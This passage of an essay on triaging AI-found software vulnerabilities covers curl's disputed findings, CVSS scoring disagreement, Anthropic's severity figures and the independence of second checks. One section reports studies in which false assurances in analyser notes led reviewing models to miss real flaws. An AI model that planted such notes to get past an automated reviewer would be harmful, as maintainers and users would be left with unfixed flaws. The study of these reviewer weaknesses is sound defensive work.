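In all three cases, the model may have described the code correctly but was wrong to claim that the behaviour breaks a security rule. Under curl's policy, problems caused by undocumented uses of the library generally don't count as vulnerabilities, because the project guarantees safe behaviour only for documented uses. A reviewer who had never read that documentation could have reproduced the behaviour in a test and wrongly confirmed the finding.

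The scan's score therefore depends on what the reviewer counts. One of the five findings was a vulnerability, and two of the five were faults that the project wanted to fix. A reviewer who counted any real behaviour that could affect security might have accepted all five.

The curl team had its own expectations. Stenberg thought the publicity around Mythos was mostly marketing, and the project judged the findings against documentation it had written itself. But the team had expected a long list of flaws, and it accepted most of the rest of the report, which described about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives. Stenberg published the full report in July, so outsiders can compare the three rejected findings with the documentation.

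The 45 findings that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl in November show the same split on a larger scale. Anthropic had rated one medium and 44 low, and the five that the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities were all low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. In total, 41 of the 45 findings (91 percent) identified a real problem, including the five (11 percent) that identified a vulnerability.

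### A bug that curl fixed without a CVE

Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes a bug whose facts nobody contested. When curl connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate covers the hostname in the address. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers `www.example.com`. Because of the bug, some builds of curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot. The project fixed the bug in December 2025 and added tests, but decided it didn't deserve a CVE number.

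The decision depended on the conditions an attack would require, and Stenberg calls the resulting severity "lower than LOW". The internet's naming system doesn't allow names that begin with a dot, so the user's machine would have to get an address for such a name another way, such as from an edited local file. A malicious server could redirect curl to the name, but the lookup would normally still fail unless an attacker already had access to the local system. The attacker would also need to run an impostor site with a matching wildcard certificate.

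The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees disputes about CVE numbers, and in June 2026 MITRE agreed with curl. MITRE is an outside judge, but it had asked curl for its reasons three times before ruling, and it quoted them in the ruling. A reviewer who had seen only the bug might have reached the same verdict, which would have been stronger support for curl's decision.

Each link in the chain is an estimate that depends on whom the reviewer has in mind. A company that runs its own naming system might find dotted names less outlandish than Stenberg does, an exception he allows for. Another reason in the post for not announcing trivial flaws is that libcurl has around thirty billion installations, and every CVE creates work for security teams all over the world. That is a fair argument, but it concerns the work an announcement creates and has no bearing on how easily an attacker could use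 the bug. A reviewer who records the two judgements separately can tell later which one decided the case.

### How a severity score works

Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of multiple-choice answers into a number from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. In version 3.1, four answers describe how easy the attack is and three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability. The eighth, scope, is whether the attack reaches beyond the security boundary of the flawed component.

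Each answer has a numerical weight. When the scope is unchanged and the flaw does some harm, the score is

$$8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI \;+\; 6.42 \times \bigl(1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr)$$

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The table explains the letters, using a flaw that curl published in June 2026. curl can read passwords from a file called .netrc. If a web address contained a username that wasn't in the file, curl could send the password of a different user on the same site. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* sets the company's answers beside those on cve.org, the public catalogue's website.

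| Question | Red Hat | cve.org |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): where can the attacker be? | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | High, 0.44 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| Harm to confidentiality (C) | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Harm to integrity (I) | None, 0 | High, 0.56 |
| Harm to availability (A) | None, 0 | None, 0 |
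| Score | 4.8 (medium) | 9.1 (critical) |

curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) rates the same flaw low. The project doesn't issue CVSS scores, which it considers a broken system, so the 9.1 came from someone else. All three ratings concern the same wrong password. If Red Hat changed only its answer about integrity, its score would rise to 6.4. If it changed only the three answers about ease of attack, the score would be 7.5, which is high.

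Red Hat explains that scores can differ because vendors build the same software differently, but that doesn't seem to account for a gap this large. CVSS defines attack complexity by conditions outside the attacker's control. The flaw requires a particular kind of address and a particular kind of password file, so "High" looks like the better rating for attack complexity.

### How consistently people score

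In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to each score written descriptions of four common flaws. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, three metrics that experts had said often cause disagreement.

One description, of a malicious PDF that exploits a memory error in Adobe Acrobat, closely resembles the caption overflow. About 60 percent of participants called the attack local, because the faulty program runs on the victim's machine, and about 40 percent chose network, because the file arrives that way. It is local in the official examples, although the guidance also recommends network when the victim could load the file either locally or over the network. On scope, participants split roughly 60 to 40 for every flaw the researchers examined, and agreement was close to what random answers would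 give. One participant said that asking ten people about scope gets "10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0, published later in 2023, dropped the scope question.

These two answers decide whether the caption overflow is critical. If an attacker can use it to take over the program, it scores 7.8 (high) with a local attack and an unchanged scope, and 9.6 (critical) with a network attack and a changed scope. A reviewer who expected a critical flaw could reach 9.6 by choosing two answers that about 40 percent of experienced users also chose for Acrobat, and could still document every input to the score.

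At least one participant worked backwards from a severity rating. This person felt that a web server revealing its version number should rate as low, so they picked "physical" as the attack vector, which means that the attacker must touch the machine. Another participant called CVSS a "veneer of objectivity" over the scorer's own opinion.

Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 of them each scored two of the same descriptions again, and 68 percent changed at least one severity level. By the published counts, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings moved to another level, 27 up and 24 down, which looks more like noise than a general change of mind. Wunder and colleagues had picked contentious cases, and two of the four repeated descriptions were of weaknesses that do no damage by themselves. Excluding those two barely changes the rate, since 25 of the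 other 59 ratings also moved.

Years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants who consult the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but a survey can't establish that the documents were the reason. Around 30 percent of participants had never consulted them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy.

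### The verdicts on Anthropic's findings

Raters disagreed with their own earlier scores in 43 percent of cases. Agreement is much higher in the figures on Anthropic's findings. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported how often the company's contractors had given the same severity as Claude. Anthropic published results for a larger set in an update on 22 May. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers, using Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

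| Date and source | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April, Carlini and colleagues | 198 reviewed reports | Contractors matched Claude's severity exactly in 89% and within one level in 98% |
| May, Anthropic | 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical | 90.6% valid; 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| September, Garrity | Those with ratings from both Claude and the maintainer; number not given | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |
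| November, Anthropic | 6,376 reviewed by outside firms | 94.2% valid |
| November, Anthropic | 1,868 in the ledger with ratings from both Claude and a firm | 88.0% matched exactly; 97.9% within one level |

The firms' 94.2 percent includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix, so it is more comparable to the 91 percent of curl's November batch that described a real problem than to the 11 percent that were vulnerabilities. The May figure of 90.6 percent covers only findings that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical, while the November figure covers every severity and several models, so the rise doesn't show that the findings improved. A high rate also doesn't show that the reviewers can recognise a false finding. Anthropic warns that the firms may have made mistakes in either direction, and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers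 had patched 629 of the findings by November.

Reviewers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less often in May than in April. Carlini and colleagues had suggested that if the April agreement held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. In the May group, reviewers found 1,587 of the 1,752 findings valid but lowered 493 of those to medium or low. That left 1,094 rated high or critical, so reviewers matched Claude's rating on at most 69 percent of the valid findings.

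By November, exact agreement was back at 88 percent. Of the findings Claude had rated high or critical in that comparison, the firms kept 96 percent at one of those two levels, compared with 69 percent of the valid ones in May. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the selection of findings could also explain the higher agreement. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting high and critical flaws. If a firm lowers a finding to medium, Anthropic has less reason to report it soon, so the disagreement may never enter the comparison.

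### Whether the firms saw Claude's rating

A firm's agreement with Claude's severity rating is much weaker evidence if the firm knew the rating beforehand, because it could have anchored the firm's judgment. Carlini and colleagues do not say whether the contractors had seen Claude's rating. According to the May update, the firms "re-assess" each issue's severity, which suggests that they started from an earlier assessment. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Claude's severity rating goes onto a finding's main report before any outside review, and does not mention hiding it from the firms.

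In the November comparison, the firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and moved most of the others to high. Across all severity levels, they lowered 169 of Claude's ratings and raised 56. However, they kept 1,079 of its 1,128 high ratings. This pattern is consistent with anchoring, since an anchored reviewer corrects a rating that seems clearly excessive but accepts a plausible one. It is also consistent with Claude's ratings being accurate.

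The comparison with the CVSS survey is suspicious but inconclusive. Participants chose the same severity level again in only 57 percent of cases, while the firms' levels matched Claude's in 88 percent. But the firms may have had a working proof of concept and written rules, whereas the participants had only a paragraph describing a deliberately difficult case. Most findings in the ledger are also rated high, which makes chance matches more likely. Two raters who assigned the four levels at random, but as often as Claude and the firms did, would still agree 46 percent of the time.

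### Checking VulnCheck's figures

VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, sells information about which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in people doubting other ratings. The September article doesn't state how many findings had both ratings. If both percentages describe the same findings and Garrity rounded them correctly, there were at least 117. With 117 findings, Claude would have rated 107 high or critical and maintainers would have rated 60 that way. A 40-point gap in a group that size is far too large to be chance.

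Anthropic's dashboard allows a rough check. On 2 November it listed 95 public CVE records from the programme, each with one severity rating, and 52 of them (55 percent) were rated high or critical. The dashboard doesn't show who assigned the ratings. If the maintainers did, the share is close to Garrity's 51.3 percent, but if Claude did, the 91.5 percent no longer describes the published findings. A table comparing Claude's ratings with the maintainers' would resolve this, but the dashboard doesn't have one.

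Garrity also questions the true-positive rate, on the weaker grounds that the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. Those counts don't show how many findings were false, because by Anthropic's definitions a withdrawn entry may be a retraction, a duplicate of a known issue, or an entry that Anthropic replaced after editing the details.

### Why maintainers give lower ratings

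Maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see when it rates a finding. Anthropic says the outside firms take these rules into account, which is why their ratings tend to be lower than Claude's. This is plausible, and the three documented behaviours in curl are examples of what a model can miss. But if the firms had the same context as maintainers, the two groups should give similar ratings. In the November comparison, the firms left almost all of Claude's high and critical ratings at those levels, while Garrity's maintainers agreed with little more than half.

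The samples of findings differ, which could explain part of that. A maintainer's rating usually exists only when the project has published an advisory, so Garrity's sample leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed or that maintainers dismissed without publishing an advisory. But different samples can't explain the gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers', because Garrity took both percentages from the same findings.

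The raters may also mean different things by the same severity label. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, points out that the ledger doesn't include the CVSS metric values for any rating, so Claude, the firms and the maintainers may each have used a different method. For instance, a flaw that requires the victim to do something can't be rated critical in curl's scheme, but it can under CVSS.

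Maintainers have reasons to prefer low ratings, too. A high rating can lead to an early release and alarm users, and in curl's case it also means handling the fix in private. The other raters also have a stake in the outcome, since Anthropic pays the firms and severe findings make its model look more capable. These interests don't make a rating wrong, but they are a reason to check it against other evidence.

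No published data separates these explanations, but Anthropic and the projects could collect data that would.

| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Firms anchor on Claude's rating | Hide the rating from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and see whether they match it less often |
| The samples differ | Publish ratings by Claude, a firm and the maintainer for the same findings, including those that Anthropic never reported |
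| The scales differ | Publish the CVSS answers or written reasons behind each rating |
| Maintainers know more | Give outside reviewers the project's rules and documentation, and see whether their ratings fall to the maintainers' level |
| Maintainers prefer low ratings | See whether maintainers still rate lower than outsiders who have the same information and no stake in the project |

For now, Anthropic's disclosure policy is generally to defer to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity. One exception is when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. A much shorter deadline then applies, whatever the maintainer thinks of the bug. Real attacks are the most reliable evidence that a flaw matters, but they happen too late to help with most triage.

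### Writing the criteria first

A project can take many of these judgements out of the reviewer's hands by making them before any report arrives. The photo library's maintainers could have agreed on these rules a year earlier:

1. A photo file may come from an attacker. The application that calls the library may not.
2. Checks in applications don't count, because the library can't rely on them.
3. A photo that makes the library write outside its reserved memory reveals a vulnerability. A photo that only makes it stop reveals an ordinary bug.
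4. A vulnerability is critical only if it works without anyone opening the photo. It is high if the attacker controls what the library writes, and medium otherwise.

Under the rules, the overflow is a high-severity vulnerability. The second maintainer had called it an ordinary bug because applications reject long captions, but rule 2 excludes that reason. The first had called it critical, but it falls short of that because someone has to open the photo. It is still high because the attacker chooses the 136 extra bytes. Either maintainer can contest the result, but only by disputing a fact or a rule. For example, the first might point out that some email programs draw a preview of a photo before anyone opens it. The maintainers can test that claim, and then decide whether drawing a preview counts as opening.

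Reviewers should answer the factual questions and apply the rules before they look at the severity in the report. Otherwise they may read the rules with an answer already in mind, like the participant who chose a physical attack to get a low score.

curl's policy shows how far such rules can go in a real project. Some of its exclusions leave little to argue about: a flaw in code that exists only in debug mode isn't a vulnerability, and the project closes low and medium reports that affect only releases more than three years old. Others need judgement. A small memory leak doesn't count but a large one can, and the policy admits that people may disagree about which is which. The severity levels are looser still. A low flaw is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit", and a medium one is less hard than that. Two members of the team could apply those definitions honestly to the dotted hostname and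 come out a level apart.

Detailed rules can also fail. CVSS has a specification, a user guide and a set of worked examples, yet its users still split 60 to 40 on scope. The advice on malicious documents was spread over more than one of those texts and was partly contradictory. A project can find such problems by having two people separately apply its rules to the same old reports, and can then rewrite any rule on which they often differ.

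Rules also have to stay fixed while reviewers are using them. curl gradually raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities during 2026, so nobody can say how many of the 36 ordinary bugs in the November batch would have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring. A project that changes its rules can avoid this problem by dating the change and re-rating a sample of earlier reports under the new rules. If a disputed report prompts a new exclusion, the project should apply it only to later reports, because a rule written to fit one report gives no independent reason to reject it.

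## What makes a second check independent

The value of a second check depends on whether it would repeat the mistakes of the first. Suppose two reviewers at different companies both confirm the caption overflow. Their agreement is strong evidence if each made their own photo and watched the special build halt, but it adds almost nothing if one of them read the other's notes and found them convincing. There are two reviewers in both cases, so counting them isn't enough to judge the evidence.

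### The definition

Two checks are independent if, given the truth about the flaw, an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. For reviewers A and B,

$$P(B \text{ errs} \mid A \text{ errs, truth}) = P(B \text{ errs} \mid \text{truth})$$

The truth here is either that the flaw exists or that it doesn't, and the equation has to hold in both cases.

The condition "given the truth" matters because good reviewers often agree by both being right. If two reviewers are each right about 90 percent of findings and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 percent of findings: 81 percent where both are right and 1 percent where both are wrong. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't indicate that one copied the other. Independence also doesn't make a check accurate, since a coin toss is independent of every reviewer but provides no information about the code.

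Checks by two people, two companies or two tools aren't necessarily independent. Two companies that run the same test script share every fault in it, and two scanners may rely on the same list of dangerous functions. But one person can make two checks that share few errors by reading the source and then opening a photo in the special build, which won't halt just because that person misread a line.

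### Two reviewers who each err 10 percent of the time

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 10 percent of false findings. If they are independent, both do so in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of cases. Now suppose that B adopts A's verdict half the time and checks properly the other half. The share of false findings that both confirm becomes

$$0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.055$$

or 5.5 percent.

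B still wrongly confirms 10 percent of false findings, because the copied verdicts are wrong exactly as often as B's own. Someone can therefore detect the copying only by counting the findings that both reviewers got wrong, not by checking B's record alone.

The table adds two assumptions: each reviewer also misses 10 percent of real flaws, and 20 percent of findings are real.

| | False findings that all reviewers confirm | Real flaws that all reviewers miss | Probability that a finding is real once all confirm it |
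|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Two, with B copying half the time | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0.80 |
| Two, independent | 1% | 1% | 0.95 |

The middle column matters to a team that asks a second reviewer to re-examine dismissed reports. When the second reviewer judges independently, 1 real flaw in 100 remains undetected, compared with 5 or 6 when that reviewer copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time.

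Reviewers can also share errors without any contact. Suppose one false finding in ten is deceptive, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 55 percent of the deceptive ones and 5 percent of the rest. Each reviewer still confirms 10 percent of false findings overall. But two reviewers will both confirm 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3 percent, of false findings, more than three times the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent. If one reviewer has confirmed a false finding, it is probably deceptive, so the chance that the other also confirms it rises from 10 percent to about 33 percent. A third reviewer could be deceived in the same way, so the time is better spent on a check that fails for different reasons.

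### How errors become shared

Hiding A's verdict from B prevents outright copying, but errors can still spread in other ways.

Two reviewers who read the same explanation may miss the same error. Suppose the finder's report traces a photo's caption from the file to the code that copies it into memory, but leaves out a function in between that rejects long captions. Reviewers who follow the report's path will tend to miss that function too. To avoid this, a coordinator can give the second reviewer only the claim: "In version 2.3, opening a photo with a caption longer than 64 bytes makes the library write past the end of the space it reserved." The second reviewer then has to find the path alone, which takes longer. Withholding the explanation also doesn't help if the claim is wrong about something that reviewer takes for granted.

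Reviewers A and B may both run the finder's test script. If that script skips the loader and calls the caption function directly, it will halt the build for everyone, so ten successful runs on ten machines count as only one test of the claim. B can avoid this by writing a new test from the claim alone and following the usual steps for reproducing a flaw. If B's own photo halts the build, a fault in the finder's script can no longer explain the result.

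If B's test fails, the finding may still be true, because a new test can contain its own mistakes. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), which introduces the bug-finding system MDASH, gives an example from the CyberGym benchmark. MDASH sometimes wrote sound inputs in one fuzzing tool's format when the task required another's, so the inputs failed. B should therefore compare a failed test with the finder's script before rejecting the claim. B's test may use the wrong file format, or the finder's script may have bypassed the loader.

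Reviewers with the same training or tools tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who learned that compilers protect this kind of memory with a canary could both have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw, where the compiler hadn't added one. Reviewers who use the same test build may also overlook the same setting that no ordinary user would switch on.

A second check is more independent when it uses a different method of analysis. If the first check relied on reading the source, the second can use fuzzing, because the crashes a fuzzer finds don't depend on anyone's understanding of the code. Fuzzing used to take far more work than reading a report, but models have reduced that work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a week of bug-hunting in which GPT-5.5-Cyber, told to look for remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, skipped reading the source and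 built a fuzzing lab within a day. But fuzzing rarely triggers a flaw that needs an unusual sequence of steps, and it can't recognise a broken privacy rule without a suitable oracle.

B can also look for evidence elsewhere in the code. Microsoft describes a Windows flaw in which the program copied a record containing a pointer and then released the same memory twice. The strongest evidence was in another file, where the programmers had made the same kind of copy and correctly followed it with the step missing here. A reviewer who finds such a comparison unaided has a reason to believe the claim independent of the finder's explanation.

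Two reviewing firms are also less independent if the finder pays both, because each has a reason to lean towards confirming the finding, even if neither sees the other's verdicts. Someone with no stake in the finding can instead choose one of the firms and pay it at a rate that doesn't depend on the verdict. It also helps to require evidence that leaves little room for judgement, such as a photo file that halts the official build, because a firm can then do little to favour its client.

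### Security firms hired by the finder

It is hard to judge how independent Anthropic's outside firms are. They are separate companies doing real tests, but Anthropic chose them, and its model looks better when they confirm its findings.

Anthropic passes each finding in this process to one of six firms, so a typical reviewed finding has only one outside verdict. The number of confirmations, 6,009 out of 6,376 reviews, depends on how strict each firm was as well as how accurate the models were.

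Whether a firm's errors are independent of the model's depends on how the firm checks a finding. It can reproduce an issue by running the model's proof-of-concept script or by writing a new one. Running the model's script would expose an invented crash, but the firm would have to write a new test or read the script carefully to catch a script that skips the loader.

The firms' commercial interest probably matters more for some claims than for others. It could affect whether a reviewer accepts that an attacker can reach the code or leaves a severity rating at "critical", but it can't make AddressSanitizer halt a sound program. It also gives firms a reason to reject false findings, because a maintainer who receives a false report may discover the mistake and remember which firm made it.

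Maintainers provide a useful second check because most would prefer to hear that their software has no flaw, so they are unlikely to confirm one just to please Anthropic. But they start from the firm's report and may repeat an error in its explanation. They also see only what the firm passes on, so they can't catch a real flaw that the firm dismissed.

Anthropic's public ledger lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Anyone can later compare the published details with the fingerprint, so the finder can't quietly rewrite a claim after a reviewer objects to it. But the ledger doesn't show whether the model and the firm made the same mistake. To find that out, Anthropic could send a random sample of confirmed and dismissed findings, as bare claims, to a firm that somebody else selects and pays.

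### Two researchers who ran the same model

Maintainers now often receive reports of the same flaw from several people. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May 2026 that duplicate AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, counted two or three reports a week on the list in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026.

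Duplicate reports don't necessarily confirm a vulnerability if they came from the same AI model. Before AI, two strangers who reported the same missing check had usually each spent hours in the code. Two people who gave the same model the same source file may have done little more than repeat one analysis. Matching reports then show that the model gives consistent answers, but those answers can still be wrong.

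The earlier caption function example shows how much independence matters. The maintainer's prior was 0.2, and a report from a model with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raised it to 0.67. A matching report from an independent run would raise it to 0.94. If half of all runs repeat the previous run's answer, the matching report raises it only to 0.77. If the model always gives the same answer, the probability stays at 0.67 no matter how many people submit the same report.

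The maintainer also doesn't know how many people ran the model and found nothing. Suppose 100 people ran it on the caption function, the runs were independent, and everyone who got a positive result reported it. The maintainer would then expect about 80 reports if the flaw was real and about 10 if the function was sound, so two reports would be strong evidence that it was sound. In practice, most people who get a result never send it, so a maintainer can't make this calculation, but they also can't assume that two reports are stronger evidence of a flaw than one.

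A maintainer may be able to tell from the reports whether they share a source. Two reports that make the same mistake, such as saying that the library reserves 60 bytes when it reserves 64, probably do. If one researcher sends a photo and the other sends output from a fuzzer that never used a model to read the source code, the maintainer has two tests. Two researchers who ran the same model can also provide tests that support each other if each built a different photo and used it to crash a clean build, although the model's two reports still can't support each other.

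If a model reports the same vulnerability that a person reported earlier, the match is weaker evidence when the earlier report was in a public issue tracker, because the model may have learned about it in training or read it during the scan.

Duplicate reports are evidence of how easy a flaw is to find. If two strangers using the same model find a real overflow within a week, an attacker using that model could find it too. A maintainer who has confirmed the flaw should therefore fix it sooner, but a duplicate report doesn't confirm that the flaw is real.

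### A second model as the reviewer

A second model is cheap enough to run on every finding from the first. But the two models may have learned from much of the same text and code, and the second usually sees the first's output when it reviews a finding. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much seeing output like this changes a model's verdict.

*Trusting the Tool*, published in October, tested how models respond to notes from a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. The researchers used 916 C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a patched version, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors. They kept the code the same and changed the notes. Some notes were true, and others were false assurances that a missing check existed or false alarms that an existing check was missing. A model could have refuted any of the false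 notes by reading the function.

False assurances did the most damage. The model deepseek-chat detected 75 percent of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64 percent when given false assurances about them. Detection also fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven models tested later. Two of the first four configurations showed no such drop, but both flagged so much code that a reassuring note had little effect. One of them, qwen-plus, cleared only 31 percent of the patched functions even when its notes were true.

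False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes increased it. deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67 percent of patched functions when given true notes and 79 percent when given false alarms. The false alarm seems to have directed the model to the right line, where it found the supposedly missing check. Across the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 24).

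In triage, a second model may therefore be better at rejecting a false finding than at reinstating a true one that was wrongly dismissed. A finding warns of a problem at a line of code, which the model can inspect. A dismissal usually rests on an assurance that the code is safe, such as "the loader rejects long captions before this point". If that assurance is false, the second model may accept it and leave the overflow in the library. A team that lets models close reports should check the reasons for closing them with particular care.

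Shahriar and colleagues showed in a June experiment that models also respond to cues with no checkable content. Susceptibility, by their measure, averaged 33.2 percent for the wording of the task, 23.5 percent for an earlier verdict, and 18.4 percent for the author's reputation. Models were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible when they could detect a flaw only by working out what the code means as when the flaw had a recognisable surface pattern.

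In that experiment, an alarming verdict made models flag more harmless code. False alarms did not have this effect in the October study, most likely because its notes were specific. A model can find and check the index in "This index has no upper bound", but "an analysis marked this code VULNERABLE" doesn't identify anything to check. This explanation is only a guess, because the models, prompts and samples also differed, but it is a reason to give a second model a precise claim without a verdict.

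Two models from different companies may not be independent. If both receive the same leading instruction, both are likely to shift in the same direction, as all eight models did when asked for violations. Reputation and earlier verdicts are less predictable sources of shared error, because some models shifted the opposite way from the rest.

Telling the model to be careful isn't a reliable remedy. In *Trusting the Tool*, the most promising instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify. It improved accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to develop it, but failed on new ones. Adding a verification step worked better. A model checked each assurance against the code in a separate call, and the auditing model was then given the list of assurances that the check had refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did not reduce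 it when the assurances were true. The gain for qwen-plus was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

Both experiments measured how one model responds to what it is told. They don't establish how often two models make the same mistake when neither sees the other's output, which is the rate the definition of independence requires. The models also read only isolated functions, and the seven later models in the October study ran with reasoning switched off.

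Even a fully independent verdict from such a model would be weak evidence. Without any notes, deepseek-chat flagged 45 percent of the vulnerable functions and, by the published totals, about 27 percent of the patched ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which would raise a 0.2 probability that a function is vulnerable to 0.29. A reviewing model is much more useful if it can write and run its own test, because the human reviewer can then rely on the test's oracle instead of either model's judgment.

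### The MDASH pilot

The pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe covered six projects (AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty) and used several kinds of checks to reduce thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes each participant's role.

| Step | Who or what did it | How separate it was from the scan |
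|---|---|---|
| Scanning the code | Microsoft's MAI Cyber model | This was the source of the findings |
| Removing duplicates | GitHub Security Lab | A different organisation, but Microsoft owns GitHub |
| Verifying findings by hand and drafting fixes | Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab | People instead of a model, but the same company |
| Fixing the flaws | The projects' maintainers | Outside Microsoft, but working from the researchers' reports |

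MDASH also has internal checks. In the general design that Microsoft published in May, some AI agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each candidate, and a later stage tries to build and run an input that triggers the flaw. The agents use several models, including one that Microsoft calls an "independent counterpoint". The pilot may have been set up differently.

Microsoft argues that a finding becomes more credible when the debating agent can't refute it, but this is true only if the debater is more likely to refute a false finding than a real one. Suppose it wrongly refutes 10 percent of real findings and correctly refutes 60 percent of false ones. Real findings then survive the debate 90 percent of the time and false ones 40 percent, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the debater shares most of the scanner's mistakes and refutes only 15 percent of false findings, the ratio falls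 to about 1.06, and surviving the debate adds almost no credibility.

Giving agents different roles doesn't separate their errors if one model fills most of the roles. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes a test where that model replaced 80 percent of the existing models in MDASH. The Decoder reports that it handles 90 percent of the tasks and passes the hard ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That combination scored about 96 percent on CyberGym, up from MDASH's 88 percent in May, so relying mainly on one model doesn't seem to have made MDASH worse at triggering flaws. But every CyberGym task contains a real flaw, so the score doesn't measure whether the debaters would catch a false report.

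Microsoft's test on a private device driver comes closer. MDASH found all 21 flaws that engineers had planted and reported no false ones. But the result doesn't show how many false candidates each stage removed, so the stages could have been independent, or one could have removed nearly all of them. The stage that runs an input to trigger the flaw depends least on the models' opinions, but it works only for flaws that such an input can demonstrate.

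According to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), a researcher checks every report from GitHub Security Lab's own AI audits, but the lab's role in the pilot was to remove duplicates. Merging five reports of one flaw shortens the list without testing whether the flaw exists, so the drop from thousands of findings to 99 doesn't show what share of them were false.

The seven FORGE researchers did the most substantial check before the reports went out, spending an average of about two days on each project. That comes to about an hour of work per report produced if it means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven people worked both days. Both figures include time spent on findings the researchers rejected.

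These researchers could avoid many of the scanner's errors, but they judged its findings while working for someone with a stake in its success. Taesoo Kim leads the FORGE Labs, and research by Kim's earlier team informed MDASH, according to an interview published by Microsoft. This is a reason to have an outsider retest some of the 99 reports and some of the findings the researchers rejected, working only from the claims themselves, though it isn't evidence that the researchers were lenient.

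By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached a release. The maintainers were the only people in the process outside Microsoft and GitHub, although all six projects came from those that GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund supports. Their fixes are some evidence that the findings were real, but the pilot was designed to make fixing easy. When a report includes a suggested fix, a maintainer can add a harmless length check in minutes without finding out whether any photo could have caused the overflow.

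## Blinded review

In blinded review, a coordinator withholds information that could sway the reviewer but isn't needed to judge the report, such as an earlier verdict or a severity rating, until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. This prevents the reviewer from copying the earlier verdict or anchoring on the rating. It is safer than asking reviewers to ignore the information, because people often don't notice when a label has influenced them.

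### What to hide, from whom and until when

The word "blinded" is vague unless the writer specifies these three things. For the caption report, a full description might be "the coordinator hid the model's severity rating from the reviewer until the reviewer had entered their own". Four kinds of blinding are useful in triage.

| What the reviewer can't see | Until when | What this removes | What it leaves |
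|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict and severity | The reviewer has recorded both | Anchoring on the model, and accepting its verdict unchecked | The model's choice of which code to examine |
| The report's origin | The reviewer has recorded a verdict | Prejudice about origin | Clues in the writing |
| A colleague's verdict | The reviewer has recorded a verdict | Copying, and anchoring on the colleague | Errors that both make because of shared training or tools |
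| Which reports are tests with known answers | The organiser has scored the results | Extra care on the tests alone | Every other bias, at its usual strength |

None of these measures removes the confirmation bias that comes from knowing the code. A maintainer who has tested the caption function for years will recognise it under any label, so the only remedy is a different reviewer or a test whose result doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes.

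The coordinator can also reveal a report's rating without stating it, for example by seeing "critical" and telling the reviewer to "take a good look at this one". Medical researchers avoid this problem with double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor clinicians know who receives which treatment. In triage, software could hide the rating and send the report directly to the reviewer.

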